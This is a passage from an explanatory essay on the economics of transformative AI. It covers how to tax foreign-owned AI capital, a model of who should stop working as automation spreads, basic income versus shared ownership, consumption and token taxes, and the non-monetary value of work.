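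Most taxes would not capture this fee. Firms deduct it from their taxable profits, and a wealth tax on residents doesn't apply to foreign owners. Wossnig finds that the country could raise revenue from it by taxing AI companies' local sales or by taxing the fee as it crosses the border. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and Wossnig presents them as a ranking of policies, not a forecast. Bastani and colleagues similarly find that European budget deficits rise if foreigners supply all the new capital, even when governments hold public services at their present level.

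Poor countries would have even less to tax. Korinek and Juelfs calculated that paying everyone in the world $100 a year would cost $790 billion, about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021. No institution can raise that much across borders. Citizens of a poor country could, like Qatar's migrants, get no share of the wealth produced around them or abroad, and unlike the migrants they would have no jobs.

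### Who should stop working first?

Suppose that a country did solve these problems and had plenty of income to share. Korinek and Juelfs ask who should then go on working. They start with one person who values consumption and free time and needs a certain minimum to survive. There are three possible outcomes:

- The person dies if unearned income and the most they could earn by working add up to less than the minimum.
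- They work if they need the money to survive, or if the pay is worth more to them than the free time they give up.
- They stop working if their unearned income covers the minimum and the pay is below a certain threshold.

The threshold is v′(1) / u′(T − c), where T is unearned income and c is the minimum. The numerator is the value of the first bit of free time the person would give up, and the denominator is the value of an extra dollar. An extra dollar is worth less to people with more unearned income, so their threshold is higher. Suppose the minimum is $10,000 a year and the threshold is half of any unearned income above that. Someone with $30,000 of unearned income would refuse full-time work that paid less than $10,000 a year, and someone with $110,000 would refuse anything below $50,000.

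Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who wants the greatest total wellbeing and counts everyone equally. The planner gives everyone the same income, whether they work or not, and assigns work to the people who produce the most. Suppose an hour of free time is worth $20 to both a surgeon and a shop assistant. The surgeon adds $200 an hour to output and the assistant adds $10, so the assistant should stop working. As machines produce more, free time becomes more valuable relative to extra goods, and the planner releases people from work, starting with the least productive and ending with the surgeon. Until the surgeon stops working, the least productive people are better off than the surgeon because they have the same income and more leisure.

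How much people enjoy their jobs affects the order in which they stop working. People who produce little and dislike their jobs stop first, while those who like their jobs enough should keep them even if they produce nothing of value. Korinek and Juelfs cite a Gallup poll in which about 65 per cent of American employees were not engaged at work, and suggest that most of these people would accept less than their present pay to stop working. The poll doesn't really show this, because someone can be bored at work and still want their colleagues' company, the status or a promotion.

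No real planner could know how productive everyone is or how much they enjoy their work, and the surgeon would have good reason to hide their skill. The model is more useful as a test of existing policies. Many welfare systems push the lowest-paid people into work, while wealthy people with valuable skills can retire early. Korinek and Juelfs think this is the wrong way round. An unconditional income would let people decide whether their jobs were worth doing. As some left, employers would have to offer the rest better pay and conditions, at least while they still needed workers.

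### Basic income, shared ownership and taxes on machines

A basic income is simple, and nobody has to prove that they are poor or looking for work. But at today's level of output, paying each American adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.3 trillion a year, about 59 per cent of federal revenue. Korinek and Juelfs accept that benefits aimed at people in need are a better use of money for now. They would start with a small basic income and tie it to the part of national income that doesn't go to workers. If that part doubled, a basic income of $1,000 a year would become $2,000 without a new vote in Congress.

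*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares basic income with giving everyone a share of the country's capital, which it calls universal basic capital. Income from these shares would grow as capital grew. Growiec and colleagues add that people must not be able to sell their shares, because ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that large companies give shares to a public fund that pays everyone a dividend. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a related idea from Bearer-Friend and Polcz, a tax on AI companies that would give the public part-ownership of them.

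Shared ownership also answers a criticism of basic income. The LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that technology leaders who recommend a basic income would leave the state to pay for the damage while they keep the technology. A legislature can also cut a basic income in any budget. Taking away shares that people legally own would probably be harder, though a government that no longer needed its citizens might not respect their property either. A public fund works best if it acquires its shares early, because once investors expect full automation, share prices will already include much of the gain.

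Taxes could fund either scheme. Their purpose would be to raise money, unlike some of the robot taxes in the economic models, which are meant to slow adoption. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, show that as capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most a government can raise by taxing labour falls towards zero as a share of output. They recommend moving first to taxes on consumption, including a tax on AI services that people buy for their own use. Taxing robots or computing power would discourage firms from building the machines that everyone would depend on, so they would introduce such taxes only if AI systems began to run themselves and used most of what they produced to build more AI. In a simple version of their model, the best tax on AI capital would then be about 4 per cent a year.

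Consumption taxes have a weakness when a few people own most of the capital, because owners don't pay them on income they reinvest. An owner who earns $100 million, spends $2 million and reinvests the rest would pay $400,000 at a 20 per cent rate, or 0.4 per cent of income. Someone who spends all of a $30,000 basic income would pay 20 per cent of that income. Korinek and Lockwood propose charging higher rates to people who spend more and using the revenue for payments to everyone. This would help with living standards but leave the owner's wealth, and any political power that comes with it, largely intact.

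Growiec and colleagues prefer taxes on capital for this reason. They expect almost all income after full automation to go to the owners of robots and computing hardware, because AI software will be plentiful and the machines it runs on will be scarce. A tax on tokens would raise money at first but later become irrelevant. But their framework leaves out most of the effect that taxes have on investment, so it can't settle the disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood.

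Taxing tokens also has practical problems. The writer Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, notes that each AI company decides how to divide text into tokens and could reduce the count without changing its service. The price of a token has also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed charge per token would soon become too heavy, or trivial if lawmakers kept lowering it. A tax on the value of sales avoids both problems.

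### What work provides besides pay

A good income might not make up for everything people lose with their jobs. Korinek and Juelfs cite the sociologist Jennie Brand, who surveyed the research and found that people who lose their jobs suffer worse mental and physical health. They often withdraw from friends, and their families are more likely to break up.

Retirement also ends paid work, but research by Raquel Fonseca and colleagues, cited by Korinek and Juelfs, found that on average it makes people happier and more satisfied with their lives. Retired people have usually planned to stop working, have a pension, and believe they have earned a rest. Their friends are often retired too. The comparison suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from losing income and status in a society that expects people to work.

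Growiec and colleagues report that people in basic-income trials generally worked only slightly less, and felt better and more secure. But no country has introduced a permanent basic income, and most people in a trial keep their jobs because the payments are small or will soon end. The results therefore show what extra money does for people who work, and are weak evidence about what people would do with forty years of free time.

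People have already adapted to much more leisure. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok estimates that Americans spent about 30 per cent of their lives working in 1870 and spend about 10 per cent now. He is not very worried about a further fall to 5 per cent. The same article quotes the fear that many countries have "a lot of young men who are doing nothing". Both views could be right, because people who work shorter hours still have colleagues and a reason to get up in the morning, while someone with no job has to find these elsewhere.

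If nobody expected anyone to work, the shame of unemployment would probably fade, but people might still miss the routine and company that jobs provide. Korinek and Juelfs think new customs and institutions could provide both, and that governments should tell people they are retiring because humanity has finished its economic task. They admit this could take a generation, since parents have long taught their children to value hard work. In the meantime, they would support jobs for people who want them but would not make benefits depend on working.

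Some people would pay benefits only to those who do something useful for others, such as working on public projects. This could keep people in touch with one another. But officials would have to decide which activities count, and Korinek and Juelfs doubt that society would agree on them. A government could instead pay for clubs, classes and volunteer projects and let people choose whether to join.

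The evidence on retirement applies least well to the young. People who retire at 65 have decades of skills, friendships and memories from work, which a 20-year-old who never starts working would have to acquire in some other way. The 20-year-old would also have no career to make the leisure feel earned.
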